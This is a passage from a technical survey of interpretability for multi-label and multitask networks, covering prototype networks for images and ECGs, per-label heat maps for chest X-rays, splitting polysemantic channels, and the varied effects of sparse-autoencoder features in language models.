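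Schlinge and colleagues tested the adapted losses on AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using 49 visible attributes such as stripes as labels. They report what share of the weights in the last layer is close to zero. From this one can estimate how many labels each prototype affects:

| Dataset | Labels | ProtoPNet: labels per prototype | PIP-Net: labels per prototype in use |
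|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Cars | 196 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| AwA2 | 49 | 40 | 6.4 |

ProtoPNet's prototypes affect little beyond their own label when each image has one label, but when images have many labels, each prototype affects about 40 of the 49, and nearly half of the weights linking it to those labels are negative. A prototype that the explanation presents as belonging to "stripes" is therefore also evidence for or against most of the other attributes. PIP-Net needed no new prototype losses because its existing ones do not depend on labels. Its prototypes remained far more selective, and it also predicted the attributes best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 94.5%, against 91.7% for ProtoPNet and 92.0% for ProtoPool.

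AwA2 makes it hard for a network to keep labels apart because its attributes describe species rather than individual photographs. Every picture of a zebra has the same labels, so a network cannot learn from zebras alone which patches are evidence for stripes and which for hooves. It also needs examples of striped animals without hooves. Schlinge and colleagues found the prototypes on this dataset especially hard to interpret, and could barely guess at concepts such as a zebra's stripes.

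### Using the co-occurrence of diagnoses

*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the contradiction itself. The network reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and predicts 71 labels that often occur together. Its separation loss pushes a recording away only from prototypes whose labels are all absent, so it never pushes a recording away from a prototype of a correct label. Its cluster loss pulls the recording towards the best match among the prototypes of all the labels that are present, so it may pull a recording with two diagnoses towards a prototype of only one.

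A further loss arranges the prototypes according to how often their labels occur together. The measure of co-occurrence, $C_{ij}$, is the number of recordings with both labels divided by the number with at least one. For consolidation and atelectasis in the CheXpert counts above, it would be 0.33. With $S_{ij}$ as the similarity of prototypes $i$ and $j$, and $P$ as the number of prototypes, the loss is

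$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\left(\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(1-C_{ij})S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(1-C_{ij})}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by making prototypes similar if their labels often occur together, and dissimilar if their labels rarely do. Sethi and colleagues justify this with the example of Q-waves, an ECG feature shared by several kinds of myocardial infarction (heart attack).

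Sethi and colleagues found that the loss raised the average AUROC over the 71 labels from 0.886 to 0.913. The AUROC is the probability that a recording with a label gets a higher score for that label than a recording without it. The best comparable network without prototypes reached 0.925.

The benefit for explanations is less clear. Each prototype still has one official label, but the prototypes of two kinds of infarction may now be nearly identical and match the same part of the recording. In that case, two prototypes with the same meaning have replaced one prototype with two labels, and the explanation is still ambiguous. Co-occurrence is also a crude guide to meaning, because it is equally high for diagnoses that produce the same sign and for diagnoses that merely affect the same patients.

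Sethi and colleagues list several features that keep the labels distinct. Each label has its own sigmoid and its own classification loss, one penalty pushes all prototypes towards right angles with one another, and another removes unnecessary weights from the last layer. A cardiologist and an internist rated how typical each prototype was of its label on a scale from 1 to 5, giving average scores of 4.29 and 3.59 respectively. These ratings do not show whether the prototypes distinguish the labels, because a recording of a Q-wave could score 5 as an example of one kind of infarction and be just as good an example of another.

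CIPL, a prototype network for multi-label medical images, identifies what different images with the same diagnosis have in common. This separates two findings only if the images differ in their other labels. If 64% of studies with consolidation also show atelectasis, as in CheXpert, two randomly chosen studies with consolidation would both show atelectasis about 41% of the time.

### Prototypes before labels

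In ProtoSSL, Song and colleagues first trained a bank of 1,000 ECG prototypes without any diagnoses. They trained the network to produce similar patterns of prototype activation for two ECGs from the same patient, and different patterns for ECGs from different patients. They matched the prototypes to the labels of a particular task only after this training.

The matching starts by measuring how well each prototype $m$ distinguishes recordings with label $l$ from those without it:

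$$q_{ml}=\frac{\bar a_m^{+}-\bar a_m^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(v_m^{+}+v_m^{-})}}$$

Here $\bar a_m^{+}$ and $v_m^{+}$ are the mean and variance of the activation when the label is present, and $\bar a_m^{-}$ and $v_m^{-}$ are the same when it is absent. An algorithm then assigns 14 prototypes to each label to maximize the total of these values, with no prototype assigned to more than one label.

This rule can give a prototype a surprising name. In an invented case with two prototypes and one place per label, the values are:

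| | Anterior infarction | Inferior infarction |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Prototype 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Prototype 1 is better evidence for anterior infarction. But assigning it to that label and prototype 2 to inferior infarction gives a total of 2.4, while the opposite assignment gives 3.3, so the algorithm names prototype 1 after inferior infarction. Such compromises are more likely when there are few spare prototypes. On PTB-XL, the ECG collection with 71 labels, the assignment uses 994 of the 1,000 prototypes.

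Each prototype is named for only one label, but every label's classifier receives the activations of all the assigned prototypes. A prototype that detects a sign common to several infarctions can therefore contribute to all of them. Song and colleagues found that each label's classifier consistently gave its own prototypes more weight than it gave the others. A prototype's name is thus a fair guide to its main use, although a full explanation would also have to list its weights for the other labels.

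There is also some evidence that the prototypes keep one meaning across tasks. When Song and colleagues matched the bank separately to three ECG collections, the same prototypes matched the same diagnosis far more often than chance. On PTB-XL, the AUROC was 0.881 with the original prototypes and 0.911 after further training on the labels. A network that used the labels to learn its prototypes from the start scored 0.900.

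Seven final-year medical students compared ProtoSSL's original prototypes with those of the network trained on labels. They judged 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes to be good examples of the predicted diagnosis, against 66.4% for the other network, even though the other network predicted more accurately. They also accepted 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches between a prototype and a patient's ECG, against 67.9%. But only one of the study's four diagnoses was an infarction (the others were two kinds of conduction block and a type of extra heartbeat), so the students never had to decide which of two similar infarctions a prototype supported. The study also included only cases that both networks had predicted correctly.

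### Changing what the explanation shows

Some remedies keep shared prototypes but try to make each one easier to understand. The simplest is to show several patches for each prototype, as *This Looks Like Those* does in the example of the Florida jay. For a shared prototype, choosing patches from different labels would help. For example, ProtoPool has a prototype for a convex tailgate that nine car models share. Most of the nine are luxury cars, but they also include the Fiat 500, so the shape of the tailgate is a better explanation than some general sign of an expensive car.

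Looking at more examples can also reveal that a prototype has no single meaning, though it does not fix the prototype. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess the concept from one image, but the guess frequently failed when they compared that image with the nearest training patch.

Even a consistent set of patches may not show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. LucidPPN separates colour from the other two: one part of the network receives the image in greyscale and learns prototypes for shape and texture, while another handles colour alone. If two species share a wing shape but differ in colour, the explanation can then present the shape as common evidence and the colour as the reason for choosing between them, whereas a single prototype for "yellow wing" would combine the two.

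The highlighted area can also be misleading. A vector deep in a convolutional network can depend on a much wider area than the patch at its position, but ProtoPNet ignores this when it enlarges its grid of similarities to the size of the image. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting each ten-second ECG into 19 overlapping one-second windows and processing each window separately, so the highlighted window contains everything that produced the match. However, one second is too short for rhythms that extend over several beats.

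None of these displays includes the weights, so a reader can learn what a prototype means and where it matched without learning which labels it supported. The network already contains that information, so an explanation could list the other labels next to each prototype, with the prototype's contribution to each. For the yellow feathers of the two warblers, the list would show equal contributions to both species, and the reader would know to look elsewhere for what distinguishes them.

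## Vision models trained on several tasks or labels

In a prototype network, anyone can look up which labels use a concept. Most vision networks have no such record, so researchers have to measure how much each unit matters to each task or rely on heat maps that highlight the evidence for each label in the image.

### Related and unrelated tasks

The visual cortex has one pathway for recognising objects and another for guiding movements. Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, suspected that this division arises because the two tasks are unrelated. They trained two copies of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, on about half a million photographs, each with a three-letter text pasted onto it. Both networks learned to sort the objects into 234 narrow classes. One also learned to sort them into 15 broad classes,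 a closely related task. The other also learned to read the text, which came in 15 versions.

To measure a unit's contribution, Scholte and colleagues replaced its weights and bias with random values centred on the learned ones. They averaged the network's probability for the correct class over 100 such replacements. If $p$ is the original probability and $\tilde p$ the average, the unit's evidence on that image is

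$$E=\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}-\log_2\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

If scrambling a unit lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75, the odds fall from 9 to 3, so the unit supplies 1.6 bits of evidence. The unit's contribution to a task is the average absolute value of $E$ over more than 500 images and all the task's classes, so evidence against the correct answer counts as much as evidence for it.

In the network with related tasks, the units in layers 2 to 5 contributed about equally to both tasks. In the network with unrelated tasks, sharing decreased towards the higher layers, although every layer had some units that contributed to both tasks. The first layer of that network also shared less than expected. Scholte and colleagues suggest that reading text requires little from this layer except horizontal and vertical lines.

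Most units in the fully connected layers near the output seemed to contribute little to either task. Scholte and colleagues attribute this to dropout, which leaves a network with so many redundant units that losing one has little effect. A method that scrambles one unit at a time will underestimate the contribution of any unit whose role other units can fill.

The experiment compared only two networks, and its results are coloured diagrams, with no number summarising how much the tasks share. The related tasks were also an extreme case, because a network that can identify a dog's breed already has the information needed to identify a dog. A breed label always implies the dog label, and the same visual evidence is useful for both tasks, so the result cannot show whether the correlation between labels or the shared evidence caused the sharing.

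Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found a similar dependence on the task in toy networks made of separate modules. The modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and they specialised more when resources were tight. This need not contradict the finding that scarce capacity makes units mix features, because a module can specialise in one function and still contain units that mix several features.

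Both of AlexNet's tasks were classification, but many practical networks combine more varied tasks, such as depth estimation, object detection and segmentation (assigning each pixel to an object or surface). Scholte and colleagues mention UberNet, a 2016 network that handles seven vision tasks at once to save memory. Researchers mostly measure the accuracy of such networks, and few have studied what their units or sparse autoencoder features mean. It is therefore unclear whether depth estimation and segmentation share units the way broad and narrow object classes do.

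### Faces and objects

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) describes a VGG16, a standard image classifier, trained to recognise both the faces of 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. The network developed a separation between the two tasks, although none was built in. The network's "face units" are the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harms face recognition, and its "object units" are the equivalent 20% for objects.

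In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) report that removing the face units lowered accuracy on faces from 92.5% to 30.5%, and removing the object units lowered accuracy on objects from 52.3% to 21.2%. Guessing would score below 0.3% on either task, so the remaining units still carried much of the necessary information. They do not report how much each removal harmed the other task, which a dissociation index would require.

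They then retrained the damaged network. It fully recovered on both tasks, even with the face units, or both groups of units, switched off throughout. Accuracy on a task declined only if they left that task out of the retraining. The original network therefore relied on these units but could learn to do without them. If an engineer removes a concept's units and then continues training, other units may learn to represent the concept.

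The location of the recovered ability is less clear. When Miao and Dobs switched the units off only at the start, retraining largely restored the object units to their original role. It restored the face units more fully when the network had to relearn both tasks than when it relearned faces alone. When the face units stayed off, the network did not seem to convert object units into replacements. Miao and Dobs did not identify the units that took over, so the recovered ability may be spread over many units or located in other layers.

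Selecting face units by their responses instead of by removal would have given a different list. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, compared four common measures of how strongly a unit prefers faces. One classed up to 20% of individual units as face-selective, while the other three found at most 3%. For whole filters in the last convolutional layer, even the best-matching measure had a correlation of only −0.29 with the ranking by removal (negative because the most important filter has rank 1). Yet filters chosen by any of the four measures were about equally good for identifying people with a separate classifier. So a filter's strong response to faces, or the information it carries about who is in the picture, is weak evidence that the face task depends on it.

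The other labels in training can also change what a network learns to label "face". Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, tested five networks on 32 photographs of objects that look like faces. They covered parts of each picture to find which pixels supported the answer "face", then calculated the share of these pixels in the regions that resemble eyes and a mouth.

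| Training tasks | Eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people and object categories | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Identify people; treat all objects as one category | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Identify object categories; treat all faces as one category | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Identify people only | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Identify object categories only | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The first three networks trained on the same images and differed only in how finely their labels divided the images. Only the network with fine labels for both faces and objects clearly relied on the eyes, the feature that matters most when people see faces in objects. Explaining all three networks with the concept "face" would hide this difference.

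The training tasks also affected how similarly the networks represented illusory and real faces. Gupta and Dobs measured this similarity with a correlation that controls for similarity to ordinary objects. It peaked at 0.31 in the network trained only on object categories and at 0.12, in an early layer, in the network trained only on identities. The identity network's features had adapted to telling real people apart, and it hardly represented face-like objects as faces. These results come from one network per combination of tasks and a small set of pictures, so the exact values could change with another training run.

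### Why heat maps for different labels look alike

Heat maps are supposed to show the evidence for one label at a time. The most common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the activations $F_d(i,j)$ of each channel $d$ on a grid of $h\times w$ positions. In the form used by Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, it gives each channel a weight for label $k$, which is the average effect of a small change in the channel on the label's score $s_k$:

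$$\gamma_d^{(k)}=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial F_d(i,j)}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$C_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_d \gamma_d^{(k)}F_d(i,j)\Big)$$

Consider a network like DenseNet-121, whose head averages every channel over the positions and then takes a weighted sum:

$$s_k=b_k+\sum_d w_{kd}\,\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}F_d(i,j)$$

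Every position in a channel has the same effect on the score, $w_{kd}/hw$, so the average effect is also $w_{kd}/hw$. Grad-CAM's channel weight is therefore the head's own weight divided by a constant. Before the negative values disappear, the maps of labels $k$ and $l$ differ at each position by

$$\frac{1}{hw}\sum_d (w_{kd}-w_{ld})\,F_d(i,j)$$

Both labels use the same channels, so if they have similar weights for the channels that are active in an image, their maps will be nearly the same. Faruqui and Dubey also rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in overall strength. If all of one label's weights were ten times those of another, the rescaled maps would be identical.

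The first worked example, with the hazy opacity and the shifted fissure, shows what this can hide. Suppose the X-ray has four patches. The opacity channel has an activation of 8 in patch A, and the fissure channel has an activation of 4 in patch B, which gives the same averages as before, 2 and 1. Leaving out the constant factor, the weighted sums are:

| Patch | Opacity | Fissure | Consolidation | Atelectasis |
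|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | −0.3 × 4 = −1.2 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After rescaling, patch A has a value of 1 in both maps. Patch B has a value of 0.44 for atelectasis and 0 for consolidation, because the method discards evidence against a label. The fissure, which distinguishes the two findings, is therefore faint in one map and missing from the other. If the fissure were also in patch A, the two maps would be identical, even though the model's score for atelectasis is twice its score for consolidation.

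Overlapping maps can still be accurate, because the model may use the same channels for both labels. But the maps don't show the weights, so a reader cannot distinguish this case from one where the maps omit an important difference.

### A separate map for each label

Attri-Net, the model by Sun and colleagues that scored well against Grad-CAM on CheXpert, uses its explanation maps to make predictions. For each label, a generator network produces a map of changes that, when added to the X-ray, should make it look as if the finding were absent. A second network, trained to recognise altered images, keeps the changes realistic. A small classifier then predicts the label using only a coarse version of the map, so evidence that is not in the map cannot affect the result.

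All labels share one generator, which takes a code for the label whose map it should produce. Labels can therefore share a network and still have distinct maps. In preliminary experiments, a generator that produced all the maps in a single pass gave inadequate ones, so it seems to help if the label influences the processing before the last layer.

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison in *Attri-Net*, using the official test images of three chest X-ray collections. They applied five existing explanation methods to a standard classifier and repeated the four-image test, in which evenly spread highlighting scores 0.25.

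| Method | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0.176 |
| LIME | 0.254 | 0.229 | 0.252 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.303 | 0.263 | 0.267 |
| Gifsplanation | 0.300 | 0.688 | 0.317 |
| SHAP | 0.351 | 0.434 | 0.306 |
| Attri-Net | 0.684 | 0.951 | 0.862 |

Attri-Net's predictions were about as accurate as the standard classifier's, with AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.875 on CheXpert. The test of the maps compares one label's maps across different images, not different labels' maps for the same image. A model could therefore get a perfect score by highlighting the same patch for consolidation and atelectasis whenever either was present, and nothing otherwise.

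The training also favours Attri-Net on this test. One of its losses penalises large changes, and the penalty is twice as heavy for X-rays without the finding. Adding this loss raised the score on ChestX-ray8 from 0.665 to 0.954. Attri-Net did less well at locating findings. On the same collection, only 16% of its highlighting fell inside the boxes radiologists drew around the finding, compared with 28% for SHAP. Training on a small number of such boxes raised Attri-Net's share to 33%.

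In another experiment, Sun and colleagues added a false clue, the text "CXR-ROOM1", to half of the CheXpert images with an enlarged heart, and trained Attri-Net on the result. The text was clearly visible in the model's average map for enlarged heart and faintly visible in the one for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although they had not linked it to that label. They suggest that this happened because the two conditions are correlated, which is also what one would expect from the training rule for the head's weights. When they trained the model to use only the centre of the image for enlarged heart, the text disappeared from the average maps.

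Faruqui and Dubey keep an ordinary classifier with shared layers and train its Grad-CAM maps. VinDr-CXR has boxes for 14 abnormalities. For each abnormality present in an X-ray, the method computes a separate map and keeps only the values of at least 0.5 after rescaling, written $G$. If $M$ is 1 inside the boxes for that abnormality and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is the share of the highlighting that falls outside:

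$$\ell = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}G(i,j)\,M(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j}G(i,j)}$$

Combining the boxes of all the abnormalities would reward a map for highlighting evidence of the wrong abnormality. The method also averages the penalties within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities, so that common abnormalities do not dominate the overall penalty.

Across four types of network, the share of highlighting inside the correct boxes rose from 5–14% to 40–63%. Most of the gain came at the lowest penalty weight Faruqui and Dubey tried. Classification changed much less. The F1 score over all labels rose slightly in three networks and fell from 0.632 to 0.618 in the fourth. They trained each version only once.

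They also caution that better maps do not prove that the predictions depend on the highlighted evidence, because they used Grad-CAM for both training and testing. The formulas show one way the maps could improve while the predictions still depend on other evidence. In the four-patch example, neither label's penalty would apply to the fissure, wherever the boxes were, because its value is negative for consolidation and below 0.5 for atelectasis. If a radiologist draws the same box for both findings, one map can satisfy both penalties, so this training would not resolve the case of two findings at the base of the left lung.

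### A channel for clocks and cauliflowers

A map shows where a channel was active, but the channel may have several meanings. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2025) found that channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The network is an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each. Unrelated concepts can therefore share a channel even when a network is trained on a single task with one label per image.

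The method first identifies channels that matter to more than one class. It measures a channel's share of the evidence for a class by multiplying the channel's activation by the gradient of the class score. A channel counts as relevant to a class if this share exceeds 3% in at least three quarters of the class's training images.

Such a channel may detect something that both classes have in common, like fur in two breeds of dog. To check, the method calculates how much each channel in the layer below contributes to the shared channel, on average, for each class. If the cosine similarity between the two classes' lists of contributions is below 0.5, the classes activate the shared channel by different routes, and the method treats that channel as polysemantic. For clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47.

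Hesse and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand, after comparing these similarities with how closely WordNet, a database of word meanings, relates the class names. Almost all pairs of classes with a similarity below 0.5 were unrelated. Channel 1660 is close to the cut-off, so the clearest evidence that it is polysemantic is that the images that activate it show two things with no obvious visual similarity.

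The method then splits the channel. Let $A$ be the input from lower channels that matter mainly for clocks, $B$ the input from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and $R$ the rest. One new channel receives $A+R$ and the other receives $B+R$. Because $R$ now counts twice, a third channel carries $R$ alone, and the network subtracts it:

$$(A+R)+(B+R)-R=A+B+R$$

The sum equals the original activation, so every prediction stays the same. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only approximates the activations it replaces.

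The clock channel responded to new images of clocks almost exactly as the original had, and barely responded to cauliflowers. The cauliflower channel did the reverse. Hesse and colleagues then averaged the results over all the channels in the last convolutional layer that met their criteria. Each value is a percentage of the original channel's activation:

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Channel for the rest |
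|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Before the split, channel 1660 could appear in the explanations of both labels. After the split, each explanation can list the part that was active. The split also makes it possible to remove one meaning, though this would somewhat affect the other. The first new channel averages −21% of the original channel's activation on images of the second class, so removing it would raise that activation to about 121%.

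Hesse and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They do not report how many channels met their criteria, so the results do not show how common such mixing is. They split each channel into only two and suggest repeating the procedure for channels with more meanings. An artificial image designed to activate the clock channel as strongly as possible still contained faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because both new channels receive $R$.

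The method also finds a channel's different meanings only when they belong to different labels. It compares the average routes for two classes, so it would miss a channel that responds to the sun and to dogs if both were labeled "happy". Clustering individual image regions, as Bağcı and colleagues do, could find the two groups without a label for either.

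## Language model features and their several effects

An image classifier rarely has more than a thousand labels, while a language model has one for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has about 256,000. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

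A language model is also a multitask network, although it has only one head and one training objective. The same layers must continue French sentences, finish sums and complete journal citations, which require different skills. Most features lie many layers below the output, and the layers in between can make the same feature support different tokens in different texts.

### What activates a feature and what it does

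As described earlier, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of feature directions $d_j$, each multiplied by a strength $z_j$. It computes the strengths from the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) $$

The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what activates feature $j$, and the direction $d_j$ determines what the feature adds to the layer. The feature's effect on the next token depends on all the later layers, which the SAE does not model.

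The reconstruction error and the penalty on the strengths do not depend on the output tokens, so the SAE's training does not reward a feature for having the same effect in every context. Researchers also usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, without examining its effect.

### One sum, many answers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Its features come from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reproduces what the model's neurons compute instead of rebuilding an activation. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5, and the two groups together produce 95.

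The "6 + 9" feature also activates in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, one measurement starts at minute 6, and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts that this measurement ends at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998.

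This feature represents one shared concept, although its strongest examples look unrelated until someone notices the sum. Its name does not show whether it supported the output 95, 45 or 1995.

The same feature can also have two opposing effects in one prompt. When the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the "4 + 5" features raise the score of "9" by default. But they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate step, and the model correctly answers 27.

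Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successful cases, so their examples show that models reuse features in this way, but not how often.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found similar reuse in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and could have found the answer by moving around it. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

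To test this, Feucht and colleagues took the part of one prompt's activation that holds the sum and copied it into another prompt. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers too high by exactly 100), and never a month. The internal 14 can therefore lead to "14" or "February", depending on the rest of the prompt.

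The experiment also showed that the model often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month. For 63% of the questions it got wrong, copying its internal sum into an addition prompt still produced the right number. For those questions, an explanation that named the sum would identify the concept correctly but miss the step that failed.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

How often does a feature have the same effect in every text? Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure this. They used SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each text $c$ in which feature $j$ is active, the method has four steps:

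1. Encode the activation at the position where the model predicts the answer, and rebuild it as $\hat{x}$.
2. Set $z_j$ to zero and rebuild the activation again.
3. Run the rest of the model from each version.
4. Subtract the token scores of the first run from those of the second.

If $s^{(c)}$ stands for the rest of the model in that text, the effect of removing the feature is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = s^{(c)}(\hat{x} - z_j d_j) - s^{(c)}(\hat{x})$$

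Both runs start from the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, so reconstruction errors do not count as effects of the feature. Removing the feature always changes the activation along $d_j$, and only the amount varies. If the effects point in different directions, the difference must come from the later layers.

Each feature has up to 64 such effects, which form a cloud of points in a space with one dimension per token. To check for a single consistent effect, FEGA scales each $\Delta$ to length 1, calls the result $v_i$, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ texts:

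$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

In a "directed ray", removing the feature shifts the scores in nearly the same direction every time. The main requirement is an average of at least 0.80. Other tests detect effects along one line with opposite signs, a few separate groups of similar effects, and effects confined to a few dimensions.

A feature can do the same job in every text and still fail the first test. Suppose a copying feature is active in 60 texts, six for each of ten words, and removing it lowers only the score of the word to be copied. Two texts have a similarity of 1 if they share that word and 0 if they don't. Each text shares its word with five of the other 59, so the average similarity is 5/59, or about 0.08.

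### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues borrow two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer indicates where to find one. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the city of Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies. They used five tasks to find features of each kind:

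| Task | What the model has to do | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier copy of a random word sequence and give the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain random words | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Complete a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
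| Token Translation | Translate a word between two languages set by the prompt | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country in which a city lies | Value-like |

For each of the first four tasks, they collected 50,000 examples that the model answered correctly. They kept the features that were active in at least 90% of the examples and met a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. This left between 4 and 78 features per task and type of SAE. For RAVEL, they trained a mask to select features that could change a city's country in the model's answers without changing its language or continent, and it selected thousands of features.

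The study compared three types of SAE. A ReLU SAE sets negative feature strengths to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies that limit across a batch of inputs and trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one.

The pointer-like features affected the model's answers. Removing the nine TopK features selected for Word Content lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The smallest effect was in the ReLU SAE on the copying task, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% when control features were removed. Some tasks also shared features. The reported overlap implies that four of the five TopK features selected for copying were also among the nine for Word Content. No feature selected for the first four tasks was also selected for RAVEL.

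The table gives the results for all pointer-like features, including those from the mixed task, and for value-like features with at least eight measurable effects. A pointer-like feature counts once for each task it was selected in.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 5 (0.06%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
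| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Opposite signs or separate groups | 0 | 12 (0.2%) | 11 (0.9%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 1,860 (24.1%) | 277 (23.7%) | 452 (25.8%) |
| No supported pattern | 159 (66.5%) | 4,760 (61.7%) | 441 (37.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |

Features of both kinds rarely have effects in one consistent direction, but the effects of value-like features more often stay within a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that even a feature for France might need several dimensions, because removing it could raise the scores of other countries, shift the scores of languages or change the grammar of the answer, depending on the wording of the prompt.

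Some of the contrast follows from how the researchers selected the features. A feature that is active in nearly all copying examples will inevitably be active across many different correct answers, so its effects are likely to vary. The comparison is also less certain because many features showed no supported pattern, and all the results come from one layer of one small model.

The test is also stricter than most explanations need. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" by 1 and also changes 10,000 other scores by 0.02 each, up or down at random. Together, the random changes have a squared length of 4, against 1 for the change to "France". The effects of two such removals have an average similarity of only 1/5, so the feature would fail the test even though its effect on "France" is always the same. The scarcity of directed rays therefore means that few features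 have a predictable effect on the whole vocabulary, but a feature that is not a directed ray may still have a predictable effect on one chosen token.

### When the name covers only part of the effect

Researchers often check a feature's name by steering with it at a single strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) varied the strength and also steered with several features at once. One feature, from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, activated most strongly on statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". If a name based on those statements described the feature's whole effect, subtracting the feature should only have made such disclaimers rarer.

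With steering, the share of answers containing disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, but the model also began to speak as "we". This style appeared in 5.6% of answers without steering and in all 36 answers at the chosen steering strength. The text stayed about as varied as before, so the change was not a sign of the model breaking down.

The evidence from a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, is weaker. Adding a disclaimer feature replaced many disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A search through the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no further case of a coherent switch. The Gemma case shows that a feature's name can leave out a second effect, but not that this is common.

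It is also unclear whether the Gemma model uses the feature to control the "we" style in ordinary text. An SAE feature's strength is never negative, so subtracting enough of its direction can produce an activation that the feature could not. Removing the feature, as Hoang and colleagues did, keeps the model closer to its normal operation.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them alone at the same setting did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre, but subtracting all three sometimes left only the outline of a recipe, filled with meaningless codes. By a strict test, 7 of 72 answers contained such codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activation equally and none of 360 for five other sets of three features. The three features can apparently fill in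 for one another, like the redundant units in AlexNet.

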